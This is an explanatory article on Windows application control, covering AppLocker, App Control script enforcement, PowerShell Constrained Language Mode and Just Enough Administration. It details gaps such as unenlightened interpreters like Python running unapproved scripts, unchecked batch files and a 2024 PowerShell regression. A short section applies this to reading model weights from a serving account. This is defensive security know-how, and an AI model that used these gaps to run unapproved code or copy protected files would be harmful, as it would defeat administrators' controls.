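# PowerShell Constrained Language Mode, AMSI and script rules in Windows application control

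## Why does approving an interpreter approve every script it runs?

Application control is a security measure that lets a computer run only the programs its administrators have approved. It is also called allowlisting or, in older texts, whitelisting. Antivirus software instead blocks files known to be bad and lets the rest through. Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* justifies the stricter method by noting that thousands of new malicious files appear every day, too many for signature-based detection to handle. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines a whitelist as a list of the applications and application components that an organisation has authorised.

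Interpreters are a weak spot in this method. An interpreter is a program that carries out a script, which is a set of instructions written as text. Python is an interpreter, and so is PowerShell, the command shell and scripting language that comes with Windows. Once an interpreter is on the approved list, it can run any script a user gives it, even one that nobody has approved.

Microsoft has added several controls to Windows to narrow this gap. Interpreters can check a script against the system's policy before running it. PowerShell runs scripts that the policy does not approve in a restricted mode called Constrained Language Mode. Programs can also use the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) to send content to the installed antimalware product before using it. All three controls work only if the interpreter supports them, and many interpreters from other vendors do not.

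### What a policy lists

Windows has two application control products, AppLocker and the newer App Control for Business (App Control). In both, an administrator writes a policy, a list of rules that describe which files may run. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing application control* (2025) accepts three kinds of rule, based on cryptographic hashes, publisher certificates or paths.

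A hash is a short number computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents gives a different number. A hash rule therefore approves one exact version of one file. It is the most specific kind of rule and the most laborious, because every update of the program calls for a new one, as Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* explains. (WDAC is an earlier name for App Control.)

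A publisher rule approves any file that carries a valid digital signature from a given software company. The administrator can narrow the rule to a particular file name and a minimum version, and updates will still run without a change to the policy. But a rule that specifies only the publisher covers everything the company has signed, including tools the administrator has never heard of.

A path rule approves anything stored in a given location on the disk, such as the Program Files folder. It is easy to create but is the weakest of the three kinds of rule. Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender Application Control* points out that hashes and signatures rely on cryptography. A path rule depends instead on the folder's permissions, so anyone who can write to the folder can add an approved program. By default, App Control checks when a program starts that only administrators can write to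 the folder.

Most policies mix the three. Microsoft gives the example of a department with many servers, where the administrator installs the usual software on a reference machine and generates a policy from it. Commercial software gets publisher rules, and one unsigned in-house application that rarely changes gets a hash rule. The policy first runs in audit mode, which only records what it would have blocked, and the administrator adds any missing rules before switching to enforcement.

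Even a crude policy can block a lot of malware. Around 2019, Microsoft found that 96% of the malware its own security product encountered was unsigned. But most malware writers presumably had no reason to sign their code, since few machines required signatures, so the figure is a poor guide to how well a policy would stop an attacker who knows what it allows.

### When the system checks

Microsoft's *AppLocker architecture and components* lists three times when AppLocker compares a file with the policy: when a process is created, when a running program loads a DLL (a library of compiled code), and when a script is run. For a new process, Windows works out the attributes of the program's main file and looks for a rule that covers them. For a script, the script host (the program that reads and runs the script) has to call AppLocker before running it, because Windows does not start the check.

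The first two checks work well for compiled programs. A compiler has already translated the program into machine instructions and stored them in a file. The operating system must load that file into memory to run them, so the program cannot skip a check made at that step. Because the file Windows checks also holds the instructions, the administrator knows exactly which code is about to start if the hash matches.

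Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* warns that AppLocker does not control what a program does after it launches, and that an approved program can use certain Windows flags to load other programs outside the rules. It advises examining each application thoroughly before allowing it. That is manageable for an image viewer, which opens pictures, but an interpreter runs the scripts it is given, and nobody can examine in advance every script that someone might write.

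### One script, started two ways

The gap is clearest on Linux, where an administrator can forbid execution from part of a disk but still let users read files there. Suppose that part of the disk holds a file called hello.py, which contains one instruction, to print the word "hello".

A user who types `./hello.py` starts the script directly, so the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, receives hello.py as the file to execute. The kernel refuses because execution is forbidden where the file is stored.

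A user who types `python hello.py` runs hello.py indirectly. The kernel receives Python as the program to execute, and Python starts because it is an approved program in an approved place. It then opens hello.py for reading, exactly as it would open a list of addresses, and prints "hello". The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) says the main purpose of a new kernel feature is to remove this difference between direct and indirect execution by letting an interpreter find out whether a file may be executed.

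Windows has the same gap. If the policy approves python.exe, the check at process creation succeeds, and python.exe then reads hello.py as data. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), a design document for the Python language, explains that most kernels can restrict the binaries they load themselves but treat Python's own files as regular data.

When a Python program reads a file, the kernel sees the same kind of request whether the file contains instructions or data. Only the interpreter can distinguish the two, so it has to check scripts against the policy and act on the result. Microsoft calls a host that does this "enlightened". If the interpreter is not enlightened, adding the hash of every approved Python script to the policy has no effect, because nothing checks those rules. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* states that a policy that allows an unenlightened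 host implicitly allows every script run through it. The page lists many third-party Java and Python engines as examples of such hosts.

AppLocker has the same limit. According to Microsoft, it covers PowerShell scripts, batch files and two older Windows scripting languages, VBScript and JScript, but not Perl scripts or the macros in Office documents. Microsoft's *Essential Eight application control* describes the Australian government's baseline, which requires organisations to restrict scripts, executables and libraries to an approved set. But on a machine with an ordinary, approved copy of Python, a policy file alone cannot restrict which Python scripts run.

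How much the gap matters depends on what the interpreter can do. App Control does not directly control batch files either, but a batch file works largely by starting other programs, and App Control checks each of those as usual. A JavaScript engine in a web browser should already run inside a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. Python on a server has no sandbox by default. The Linux kernel documentation cites Python as a case where scripts can make arbitrary requests to the kernel and open arbitrary files.

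PowerShell reaches about as far through two other Microsoft technologies. It runs on .NET, which includes a runtime and a very large library of ready-made code, and an unrestricted script can use nearly all of that library. It can also use COM (Component Object Model), an older Windows mechanism that lets one program operate another's components, for instance to fill in an Excel spreadsheet. Some COM components are powerful enough that App Control has a built-in allowlist for them.

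### Four routes into an interpreter

The hello.py example involved a file, which is the easiest case to control. Code can reach an interpreter by four routes, and a control that covers one may miss the others.

1. A script file. The user names a file and the interpreter runs it. The file has a location, contents and perhaps a signature, so a policy can judge it, provided that the interpreter submits it.

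2. An imported module. Most scripts bring in further files of code, called modules, and the interpreter searches a series of folders for each one. The first match wins. Dower mentions a common accident, in which a developer names a script random.py and thereby displaces the standard Python module of that name. An attacker who can write to one of those folders can do the same on purpose. Checking the first script is worth little if the interpreter does not also check what the script imports.

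3. A command-line string or typed input. Python and PowerShell both accept code as part of the command that starts them, or line by line from someone at the keyboard, or through a pipe from another program. There may be no file at all.

4. Text generated while the program runs. A running script can assemble a piece of text, or fetch one from the network, and tell the interpreter to execute it. In Python the functions `exec` and `eval` do this.

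The first and third routes differ less than they seem to. In *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, a July 2024 draft of the Linux patches, Salaün wants the same restrictions to apply whether the user runs a Python script directly, passes its name to the interpreter or redirects it into the interpreter's input. In the last case the input is still a file, which the kernel can identify. If another program reads the file and pipes the text to Python, the kernel can no longer connect the text to the file. Salaün concludes that a secure system should be able to forbid piped code, command-line code and interactive sessions altogether, because nothing reliably identifies where the code came from.

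Generated text is harder to forbid because ordinary software depends on it. Python uses the same machinery to compile imported source files, and Dower reports that attempts to take such abilities away from untrusted code have failed repeatedly. The remaining option is to inspect the text when the interpreter compiles it, since by then it is usually no longer obfuscated. Pickle, a Python format for storing objects, is a borderline case because a pickle file would normally be considered data, but loading one can run code.

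The last two routes also defeat defences other than application control. *PEP 551* (Dower, 2017), an earlier proposal that Dower later withdrew, describes code that Python downloads in encoded form and runs from memory. File permissions don't stop this code because it never touches a file, and the approved list doesn't stop it because Python is already approved for other work. Most malware scanners of the time also missed it because they looked for recognisable code on the disk or the network.

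### Why this matters on a machine that holds model weights

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that training has adjusted until the model performs well. They are stored on disk as large files. Anyone who copies the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can run it without its developer's safeguards and without paying to train it. Security frameworks for AI developers therefore grade defences by how capable a thief they could stop from stealing the weights.

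A server that runs the model has to load these files, so at least one account on it must be able to read them. A process has the same access to data as the user who runs it, as Microsoft notes in explaining how malware could send sensitive information out of an organisation. Any script that runs under that account can therefore open the weights. It needs no administrator rights or system flaw, and its reads look much like the server's normal reads to the kernel. Application control that approves Python without restricting its scripts does not prevent this, though limits on network traffic may still stop a copy of the weights from leaving.

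Removing an interpreter would stop it from running any scripts, and Microsoft recommends blocking cmd.exe, the Windows command processor, where nobody needs it. But much of the software that trains and serves AI models is written in Python, so the machines that run it often need the Python interpreter.

### Microsoft's products and their names

Microsoft has renamed its main application control product several times, and the old names still appear in manuals, settings and research papers. Microsoft started with Software Restriction Policies, then built on them to create AppLocker, which it released with Windows 7 in 2009. AppLocker rules can apply to particular users or groups, so it is still useful on shared computers.

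The second product came with Windows 10 in 2015. It was part of a package called Device Guard and was known as configurable code integrity, according to Microsoft's *WDAC and AppLocker overview*. Microsoft later renamed it Windows Defender Application Control, or WDAC, and then App Control for Business. Unlike AppLocker, it covers drivers as well as applications, and each policy applies to every user of the machine.

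App Control meets the Microsoft security response centre's published criteria for a security feature, but AppLocker does not. AppLocker now receives only security fixes, and Microsoft recommends App Control to anyone choosing between them. According to Microsoft, AppLocker is enough for the lowest of the Australian scheme's three maturity levels, while the upper two require App Control.

The May 2019 update to Windows 10 gave App Control support for multiple simultaneous policies and for path rules, which AppLocker already had. With a follow-up patch, it also made the option to turn off script enforcement work properly. Microsoft said customers had asked for this because they wanted to deal with executables, libraries and drivers first and script hosts later. An organisation can therefore truthfully report that it runs App Control even if its PowerShell scripts run unchecked.

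Microsoft's engineers also worked on the problem outside Windows' own script hosts. Dower, who worked at Microsoft, told Python's developers in 2017 that the proposal for Python had grown out of the company's efforts to make scripting languages less useful to intruders (Edge, 2017, *Python security transparency*). Most of that work had gone into PowerShell. Windows PowerShell 5.1 was the first version to support App Control.

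## How does Windows decide whether a script may run?

App Control can check a script against the policy, but it cannot stop the script by itself. The script host has to request the check and then act on the result. Microsoft calls this script enforcement, and every App Control policy includes it unless an administrator turns it off. Hosts request the check through Windows Lockdown Policy (WLDP), a small set of Windows functions that any program can call.

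### The exchange between host and policy

Suppose a user runs a script called report.ps1 in a recent version of PowerShell, on a Windows 11 machine that enforces an App Control policy. The exchange goes as follows.

1. The user starts PowerShell. Windows checks its program file against the policy, as it does for any program, and the file passes.
2. PowerShell calls WLDP to find out whether the machine as a whole is under a policy.
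3. PowerShell opens report.ps1 and receives a handle, which is a reference to that open file.
4. PowerShell passes the handle to WLDP, along with an identifier for itself and an optional note for the log.
5. App Control evaluates the file against the active policies, returns a result and records it in the event log.
6. PowerShell runs the script, runs it with restrictions or refuses it, depending on the result.

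Windows refuses to load an unapproved program, but the kernel plays no further part once PowerShell has started and opened a script file. PowerShell can then read the script, and could run it whatever the policy check returned. An administrator who approves a script host therefore relies on its developers to have correctly written the code that enforces the result.

PowerShell makes the same request for the modules that a script imports. According to Microsoft, the policy must also approve any module that an approved module loads and any file that an approved script dot-sources. Dot-sourcing runs a second script as though its text were part of the first. Because commands typed at the keyboard have no file to check, PowerShell puts the whole interactive session into Constrained Language Mode, which allows ordinary commands but blocks access to arbitrary code.

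### The older call and its replacement

PowerShell has used two WLDP functions for these requests. The older one, WldpGetLockdownPolicy, works in every version from 5.1 onwards. The host fills in a short record with its own identity, the script's full path and name, and optionally a handle to the file. If the host leaves the name empty, it gets the state of the whole machine.

The function returns one of three states: none, audit or enforce. Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell* explains what they mean for a single file. "None" lets the script run in Full Language Mode, which is unrestricted PowerShell apart from a few precautions. "Audit" lets it run with no restrictions at all. "Enforce" means the policy does not approve the file, so PowerShell runs it in Constrained Language Mode. No state means that the host must refuse to run the file, so each host's developers had to decide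 what "enforce" should mean for their scripts.

Identifying a script by its name also makes it possible for someone to put a different file at the same path after App Control checks the original and before the host reads it. The host would then run code that App Control never examined. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

The replacement, WldpCanExecuteFile, requires a handle to a file that is already open. Microsoft's *WldpCanExecuteFile function (wldp.h)* also tells developers not to store the result and to treat the permission as revoked once the host closes the file. A host that follows both instructions calls the function again each time it opens a script, even if the script passed an earlier check.

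PowerShell has used the new function since version 7.3. Its three possible results are instructions about the file:

- *Allowed.* PowerShell runs the script in Full Language Mode, with the same few precautions as before.
- *Blocked.* PowerShell reports an error and does not run the script.
- *Require sandbox.* The policy does not approve the script, but the host may run it with restrictions. In PowerShell that means Constrained Language Mode.

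Microsoft distinguishes a file that the policy "disallows", which gives the second result, from one that the policy merely does not approve, which gives the third. An administrator can presumably block a script completely by writing a rule against it, while a script that no rule mentions still runs in restricted form.

The new interface can also verify code outside a file, such as text in memory or in a stream. It includes a general identifier for hosts that Microsoft has not listed, so other vendors can use it. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, can now do so. The interface needs Windows 11 build 22621 or later. On older systems PowerShell falls back to WldpGetLockdownPolicy, which it also uses on newer systems to find the state of the whole machine.

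### Signed scripts and root certificates

Publisher rules work for scripts as well as programs, but a signed script's certificate chain must also end in a root certificate that the machine trusts. A certificate authority signs the software company's certificate, and another authority may sign that authority's certificate, and so on up to the root. Windows keeps a store of trusted roots.

Windows validates a script's signature with WinVerifyTrust, its general function for checking signatures. The script passes only if the root certificate is in the machine's store and the policy allows the signer. For an executable file, App Control does not require the root to be installed.

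The policy's format probably explains the difference. According to Microsoft's instructions for Defender for Endpoint, a publisher rule can contain a hash that uniquely identifies the certificate authority. When App Control validates an executable, it can match the authority against the policy alone, but WinVerifyTrust is a general-purpose function that relies on the machine's list of trusted roots.

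The extra condition matters most to an organisation that signs its software with certificates from an in-house authority. If the administrators write the policy correctly but forget to install the authority's root certificate, the in-house programs will run but the in-house scripts will fail validation. Scripts signed under a well-known commercial authority rarely have this problem because Windows normally trusts that authority's root certificate already.

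A Microsoft signature does not guarantee approval either. Several Defender for Endpoint features use PowerShell scripts, and Microsoft tells customers who enforce script rules to add a rule for the scripts' publisher name. Otherwise, those features do not work as expected. Microsoft recommends a publisher rule over a path rule.

### One task in five formats

The outcome depends on the host that runs the script, so the same task can succeed in one language and fail in another. Suppose a user wants to copy a file from one folder to another and has permission to read the first and write to the second. The user writes five scripts for the task. The policy is in enforcement mode with script enforcement on, and it approves Windows' own programs and an ordinary copy of Python but none of the five scripts.

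| File | Host | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy.ps1 | PowerShell | Runs in Constrained Language Mode, and the copy succeeds | PowerShell restricts unapproved scripts, but its ordinary copy command remains available |
| copy.vbs | wscript.exe | Does not run | This host refuses every script that the policy does not approve |
| copy.hta | mshta.exe | Does not run | This host refuses all code while script enforcement is active, approved or not |
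| copy.bat | cmd.exe | Runs, and the copy succeeds | App Control does not check batch files, and the copy command is part of cmd.exe, so no other program has to start |
| copy.py | python.exe | Runs without restriction | Python never submits the file to App Control |

The .vbs file is a VBScript program, and the .hta file is an HTML application, a small desktop program written like a web page. The policy blocks both and lets the other three copy the file.

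The three scripts that ran are restricted in different ways. Constrained Language Mode would stop the PowerShell script if it copied the file by calling the .NET library directly. App Control would block an unapproved program if the batch file started one to do the copying. The Python script could use any function in Python's own library. App Control would still check any compiled program or DLL that the script tried to load, but the script can copy a file without either.

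Adding the hash of each file to the policy would change only two rows. The PowerShell script would run in Full Language Mode, and the VBScript program would run. The HTML application would still fail, and the batch file and the Python script would run as before.

Python is the unenlightened host in the table, so a policy that allows Python implicitly allows all Python scripts. Microsoft advises customers to ask the vendor whether a host works with App Control, and Microsoft's *Understanding Application Control events* warns that most hosts from other vendors do not. If a host doesn't, an administrator can either accept all of its scripts or block the host. AppLocker administrators have the same choice. Helge Klein's *AppLocker* points out that blocking perl.exe stops every Perl script.

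### What the event log records

Each time a host submits a script, App Control writes an entry to an event log it shares with AppLocker. Event 8037 means the script passed. Event 8029 means it failed under an enforced policy, and event 8028 means it would have failed if the policy had not been in audit mode.

Event 8029 describes the script as blocked, but App Control records the event before the host has acted. In the example, the PowerShell script would produce this event and still copy the file. AppLocker's event 8007 has the same defect. Microsoft's *Querying App Control events centrally using Advanced hunting* says that the script "can't run", while Microsoft's reference page on script rules explains that "blocked" PowerShell scripts run in Constrained Language Mode. The reference page is the better guide because it covers PowerShell specifically. For someone investigating an intrusion,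 either event shows that a script failed the policy, but evidence of what the script then did has to come from elsewhere.

The batch file and the Python script would not appear in this log because no host submitted them. The log would therefore record a block for one script that copied the file and nothing about the two others that did. App Control's other log, which covers programs and drivers, would not normally help because it records blocked files but not approved ones such as python.exe. Server Core, an edition of Windows Server without the usual desktop, does not include the script log.

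The same limitation affects any policy that an administrator builds from audit-mode results. This method can find PowerShell scripts that need approval but not Python scripts, so an administrator might wrongly conclude that a department does not use Python scripts.

### Hosts that change behaviour in audit mode

Audit mode lets unapproved executables run, but some script hosts restrict code anyway. HTML applications stop working as soon as any policy with script enforcement is active, even if that policy only audits. The same applies to code run through MSXML, Microsoft's component for processing XML documents. A company that relies on an old HTML application could therefore lose the use of it on the first day of an audit-only trial.

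Interactive PowerShell enters Constrained Language Mode if at least one active policy is enforced and at least one has script enforcement on, even if these are different policies. Suppose a machine has an enforced policy for programs, with script enforcement off. An administrator then adds a second policy in audit mode, with script enforcement on, to see which scripts it would affect. PowerShell now restricts typed commands, although neither policy would cause this alone.

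Under an audit policy, PowerShell 7.4 and later versions run an unapproved script file without the errors that Constrained Language Mode would normally cause, and log each restriction that would have applied. The log helps because, as Microsoft admits, it can be hard to tell why a script has failed in that mode. Earlier versions log only that the script would have failed the policy, not which lines would have stopped working.

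### Option 11 and COM objects

An administrator can turn off script enforcement with policy option 11, "Disabled:Script Enforcement". The policy still controls programs, DLLs and drivers. In the example, the PowerShell script would run in Full Language Mode, and the hosts for VBScript and HTML applications would no longer refuse code because of the policy. The batch file and the Python script would run as before, since script enforcement never applied to them.

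A machine can have several policies, each with its own copy of the setting. To restore unrestricted interactive PowerShell, the administrator must choose option 11 in all of them. Microsoft does not support this option on Windows Server 2016 or the 2016 long-term edition of Windows 10, where it can have unexpected effects on scripts.

Option 11, which turns off script enforcement, does not affect App Control's allowlist of COM objects. A host can call a WLDP function to check whether a particular component is safe to use. VBScript has few abilities of its own and normally copies files through a COM object, so the allowlist still limits what a VBScript program can do.

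The built-in list of COM objects suits most applications, but some organisations depend on objects outside it. Since the May 2019 update to Windows 10, administrators have been able to allow more objects by adding their identifiers to the policy, or to deny objects that the list would permit. App Control logs a blocked object as event 8036. AppLocker has no such list, according to Microsoft's *Windows Defender Application Control and AppLocker feature availability*. PowerShell 7.2 and later partly make up for this by preventing scripts from using COM objects when AppLocker has locked down the machine.

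### How AppLocker's script rules differ

AppLocker's script rules cover five file extensions: .ps1, .bat, .cmd, .vbs and .js. Its default rules let administrators run any script, and let everyone run scripts in the Windows and Program Files folders. If an ordinary user kept the five example files in a personal folder, AppLocker would block the batch file, which App Control allows. Its script rules wouldn't cover the HTML application, although App Control blocks it. Both products would put the PowerShell script into Constrained Language Mode, and neither would check the Python script.

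In a discussion below Poulsen's March 2026 announcement of a Microsoft training session, Jeffrey Sutherland of Microsoft explained that AppLocker's publisher rules do not follow a signature up to its root certificate, whereas App Control requires the complete chain. Because AppLocker rules don't specify a root, Microsoft's tool for converting them to App Control produces rules that accept any root from a certificate authority in Microsoft's trusted root programme. Sutherland said the conversion generally works well but needs thorough testing. AppLocker rules that apply only to certain users will cover the whole machine after conversion.

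AppLocker has no function that a host can call to check whether a policy is in force, so PowerShell writes two small test files to the user's temporary folder and tries to run them. If AppLocker restricts them, PowerShell switches to Constrained Language Mode. The default rules block an ordinary user's test files because the temporary folder is not an approved location. An administrator's test files should pass, which would leave that session unrestricted.

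This method broke in Windows 11 24H2, released in late 2024. In April 2025 Patch My PC, which makes software for updating Windows machines, reported that PowerShell scripts were running in Full Language Mode on machines whose AppLocker rules should have restricted them. It tested two lines of code, one to display the language mode and one to print "Hello" through .NET. When typed into a PowerShell session, the first line showed Constrained Language Mode and the second failed. Both lines ran when they were saved as a script and started from the same session, and the mode displayed was Full Language Mode. An administrator who checked the mode only by typing commands would have missed the problem.

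Patch My PC then replaced PowerShell's main library with the copy from the previous version of Windows, and the restrictions returned. The newer library called WldpCanExecuteFile first. If the result was "allowed", it ran the script unrestricted without checking AppLocker's rules. According to Microsoft's documentation, Windows PowerShell 5.1 does not support this function, but Patch My PC found that the copy in Windows 11 24H2 used the function whenever it was present. Part of this explanation comes from reverse engineering. The replacement test is strong evidence that the library was at fault, and Microsoft's later fix is consistent with the explanation.

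Microsoft corrected the result in its May 2025 security update, so WldpCanExecuteFile now returns "require sandbox" for a script that AppLocker restricts, and PowerShell responds with Constrained Language Mode. Windows Server 2025 had the same fault. BornCity's *Windows 11 24H2* reports that PowerShell 7 needed a separate correction, which arrived in version 7.6 and restored the check of AppLocker's rules after the new call. The control failed without an attack because Microsoft had changed how one host used one result, while the administrators' rules stayed in place.

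Patch My PC advised its readers to move to App Control, which still receives investment and new features, according to Microsoft's *Review Windows PowerShell and AppLocker*. Poulsen announced a session on a new model of script enforcement that would behave consistently across script hosts, so that developers could stop using APIs described in the announcement as "vintage". The model could remove some of the differences between PowerShell, VBScript and HTML applications, but it would affect Python only if Python's developers, or whoever supplies a particular copy, added calls to WLDP.

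## What can PowerShell still do in Constrained Language Mode?

Constrained Language Mode keeps PowerShell usable on a machine that enforces application control. Simple scripts often work unchanged. Many scripts for advanced administration fail until an administrator approves them in the policy, and each approval adds code that the organisation has to trust.

### Origin in Windows RT

Microsoft designed Constrained Language Mode for Windows RT, a version of Windows for devices with ARM processors, such as the first Surface tablet. Windows RT ran only apps that Microsoft had signed and certified, a restriction called User Mode Code Integrity (UMCI). It also came with PowerShell, a signed program that, without limits, would have let users run any code they liked. Every PowerShell session on these devices therefore ran in this mode, which Microsoft's *about_Windows_RT* calls a companion to UMCI.

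In dsf3g's forum discussion *Windows RT* (2012), a Surface owner called MattG reported being unable to load home-made compiled modules, use COM objects or change the default session settings to Full Language Mode. MattG concluded that many scripts would need rewriting to use less .NET and more of PowerShell's own commands, which is still the usual advice.

Device Guard brought UMCI to Windows 10, where Constrained Language Mode serves a wider purpose. Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language Mode* (2017) recommends system-wide policies for high-value machines that need protection from malicious administrators or intruders with an administrator's password. Someone still has to manage those machines, usually with PowerShell.

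### What remains

PowerShell has four language modes, which determine how much of the language a session can use.

| Mode | What a user can do | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Full Language | Use everything in PowerShell | The default, and approved scripts under a policy |
| Constrained Language | Run commands and write scripts, with a limited set of object types | Typed commands and unapproved scripts under a policy |
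| Restricted Language | Run commands, but not assign values or call methods | Reading module manifests, the files that describe a module |
| No Language | Run commands only, without variables or scripts | Just Enough Administration, a system of limited remote sessions |

In Constrained Language Mode, a script can use variables, loops, conditions, functions and error handling. It can start other programs, which App Control checks as usual, and use PowerShell's own commands, called cmdlets. Microsoft says the cmdlets in Windows modules keep full access to system resources, with a few exceptions.

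Scripts in Constrained Language Mode mainly lose direct access to .NET. Microsoft's *UseConstrainedLanguageMode* (2026) gives the example of a script that downloads a web page. PowerShell blocks the script if it creates a .NET WebClient object to fetch the page, but allows the download if it uses the cmdlet Invoke-WebRequest. The cmdlet runs code that Microsoft has compiled for one task, whereas direct access to .NET would let the script's author combine thousands of functions in any way.

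Constrained Language Mode does little to protect confidential files, such as a model's weights, because an ordinary cmdlet can copy any file that the user's account can read.

### Routes to arbitrary code

The first group of restrictions blocks ways for a script to run code that the policy has not approved. Many of these methods use .NET to call Win32 functions, which Windows provides for compiled programs. A script that can call any Win32 function can do nearly everything a compiled program can, so an attacker would have little need to get a program past App Control.

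The most direct way to create a program from within PowerShell is the cmdlet Add-Type, which can compile C# code and load the result. In Constrained Language Mode, Add-Type can still load signed assemblies, which are compiled .NET libraries, but it cannot compile new code. PowerShell also blocks the `class` keyword, because a class written in a script amounts to a C# type definition.

The mode also limits which existing .NET types a script can use. A type describes a kind of object, such as a date or a running process, and the methods, or built-in operations, it supports. A script can call methods only on types in Microsoft's approved list, which has fewer than a hundred names, including text, numbers, dates, IP addresses and lists. It can convert text to capitals, for instance, because text is an approved type. For other types, it can generally read an object's properties but not change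 them.

The list of allowed COM objects is shorter. Its three objects store pairs of names and values, work with files and match text patterns. Microsoft blocks the others because they can expose Win32 functions that have probably never been hardened against attack, so a script that fills in an Excel spreadsheet through COM would stop working.

In Constrained Language Mode, PowerShell can convert a value to another type only if that type is approved. Conversion may run a constructor, the code that builds a new object of that type. Without this restriction, a script could use conversion to run code without calling any method by name.

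In May 2018, Microsoft extended Constrained Language Mode to disable the ScheduledJob module, which stored jobs in a .NET format. Loading data in that format could run an attacker's code. Microsoft advised administrators to use the Windows Task Scheduler instead.

### The boundary between trusted and untrusted scripts

The second group of restrictions exists because PowerShell can run approved and unapproved scripts in the same session. The approved ones run in Full Language Mode. If an unapproved script could call their internal functions, or insert its own code among them, it could escape its restrictions.

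Dot-sourcing is an obvious danger, since it runs one script as though its text were part of another. Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language mode and the Dot-Source Operator* (2018) demonstrates the rule with two files on a locked-down machine. MyHelper.ps1 defines a function that prints a line of text by calling .NET directly. MyScript.ps1 dot-sources that file and calls the function. The policy approves scripts with a certain signature, and the result depends on which files have it:

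- With neither file signed, dot-sourcing works because both run in Constrained Language Mode. The function then fails when it calls .NET.
- With only MyHelper.ps1 signed, PowerShell reports an error and does not dot-source it, because the two files would run in different modes.
- With both files signed, everything works in Full Language Mode.

Microsoft advises keeping all parts of a script in the same mode. This causes a problem for a PowerShell profile, a script of personal settings that PowerShell runs when it starts. PowerShell dot-sources the profile into the interactive session, which is always constrained under an enforced policy. An unsigned profile that calls .NET fails because Constrained Language Mode blocks the calls, and a signed one fails because its mode differs from the session's. Microsoft's only solution is to keep the profile simple and leave it unapproved.

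A module's author chooses which functions to export, or make available outside the module, and which to keep as private helpers. A wildcard (`*`) exports all of them. If the module also dot-sources other files, an attacker might replace one of those files with their own script and so reach the private functions. PowerShell reports an error for a module that combines wildcard exports with dot-sourcing, even if the policy approves the module. Microsoft recommends listing each exported function by name and never dot-sourcing a script inside a module.

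Invoke-Expression runs text as PowerShell code, as `exec` does in Python. The text may have come from a user or a website, and PowerShell cannot check its origin, so it runs the text in Constrained Language Mode even when an approved script issues the command. Text generated while a program runs is the hardest input to an interpreter to control, and this approach restricts what it can do without forbidding it altogether.

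PowerShell also hides untrusted functions from trusted ones. Otherwise, a user could define a function with the same name as a command that an approved module calls, and the module might run the user's function instead. A similar problem happens by accident in Python when someone names a file random.py and Python imports it instead of the standard random module.

PowerShell disables the Enter-PSHostProcess cmdlet on a locked-down machine, even for approved scripts. The cmdlet lets a developer connect to another PowerShell session on the same machine to debug it, but a user in a restricted session could use it to get into someone else's.

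### An approved module in a restricted session

A session in Constrained Language Mode can still run commands from approved modules, which themselves run in Full Language Mode. The PowerShell modules that come with Windows carry Microsoft's signature, and most policies approve them. When a user types Install-WindowsFeature, for example, the module behind that command can use .NET freely. The user's session stays in Constrained Language Mode, so the user doesn't gain the module's access to .NET.

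The arrangement can fail when the user passes a value to the module. Microsoft's example is an approved module whose Create-ConnectionOnPort command opens a connection on a numbered port.

1. The user types `Create-ConnectionOnPort -Connection 22`.
2. PowerShell finds that the command expects a value of the type ConnectionPort, which the module's author invented. The user has supplied an ordinary whole number.
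3. PowerShell would normally convert the number by running ConnectionPort's constructor. It has to do this before the command starts, so the restrictions of the user's session apply.
4. ConnectionPort is not an approved type, so PowerShell reports that it cannot convert 22, and the command never runs.

The command fails even though the number is valid and the policy approves the module. Approving the module another way would not help, because the conversion happens in the user's constrained session. The module's author could avoid the problem by accepting a whole number and converting it inside the module, which runs in Full Language Mode. Microsoft's script checker looks for unapproved parameter types even in signed scripts, probably for this reason.

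### Why the mode needs a policy

Any user can put a PowerShell session into Constrained Language Mode by changing one property. The restrictions take effect at once, and a direct call to .NET fails. But the user can open a second PowerShell window, which starts in Full Language Mode. Microsoft says setting the mode this way is useful only for experiments.

Users can't escape an application control policy by opening a new PowerShell session, because the policy applies to every new session. It also controls the other programs on the machine. Without that control, a user could run a different interpreter or a compiled program instead, so even a perfectly restricted PowerShell would achieve little.

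As a compromise, some organisations have used `__PSLockdownPolicy`, an environment variable (a named setting that programs read when they start). Microsoft's developers created it for testing and advise against relying on it because an attacker can easily change it.

In an employee's personal tests, published in Microsoft's *PSLockDownPolicy and PowerShell Constrained Language Mode*, PowerShell read only the machine-wide copy of the variable and ignored a user's own copy. That suggests an ordinary user could not remove the restriction so easily. An administrator still could, and the variable leaves every other program uncontrolled. The employee also found that it restricted scripts running under Windows' built-in system accounts, including those that the IT department used to manage machines. Application control policies are better in both respects because they take precedence over the variable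 and can exempt individual scripts.

### How Just Enough Administration differs

Just Enough Administration (JEA) also restricts PowerShell, but it limits what a particular person can do on a machine. An administrator creates a special connection point on a server and lists the commands each role may use there. People in those roles connect remotely, in sessions that run in No Language mode, so they cannot write scripts. They also have no direct access to files.

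Microsoft's example of JEA is staff who maintain DNS, the service that translates names into network addresses. DNS often runs on a domain controller, the server that manages an organisation's accounts. Repairing it there requires local administrator rights, which on a domain controller means joining a group that controls the whole network. With JEA, the staff can connect from an ordinary account and restart the service or repair its stored addresses. Their commands run under a temporary privileged account, and the server records what each person did.

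By contrast, a user in Constrained Language Mode has a general-purpose shell and can open any file the account has permission to read. JEA can withhold file access from someone who only needs to restart a service. But it controls only the sessions that go through it, so an administrator who wants to stop unapproved software on the same server still needs application control.

### What the mode breaks

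The restrictions stop a lot of legitimate software, including some of Microsoft's own. Defender for Endpoint, its security product for company networks, adjusts how it starts PowerShell to suit Constrained Language Mode but still needs the publisher rule for its scripts. Administrators can create that rule from one of the scripts, but the scripts are in a protected folder, which Microsoft tells them to open from a command window running under the Windows system account.

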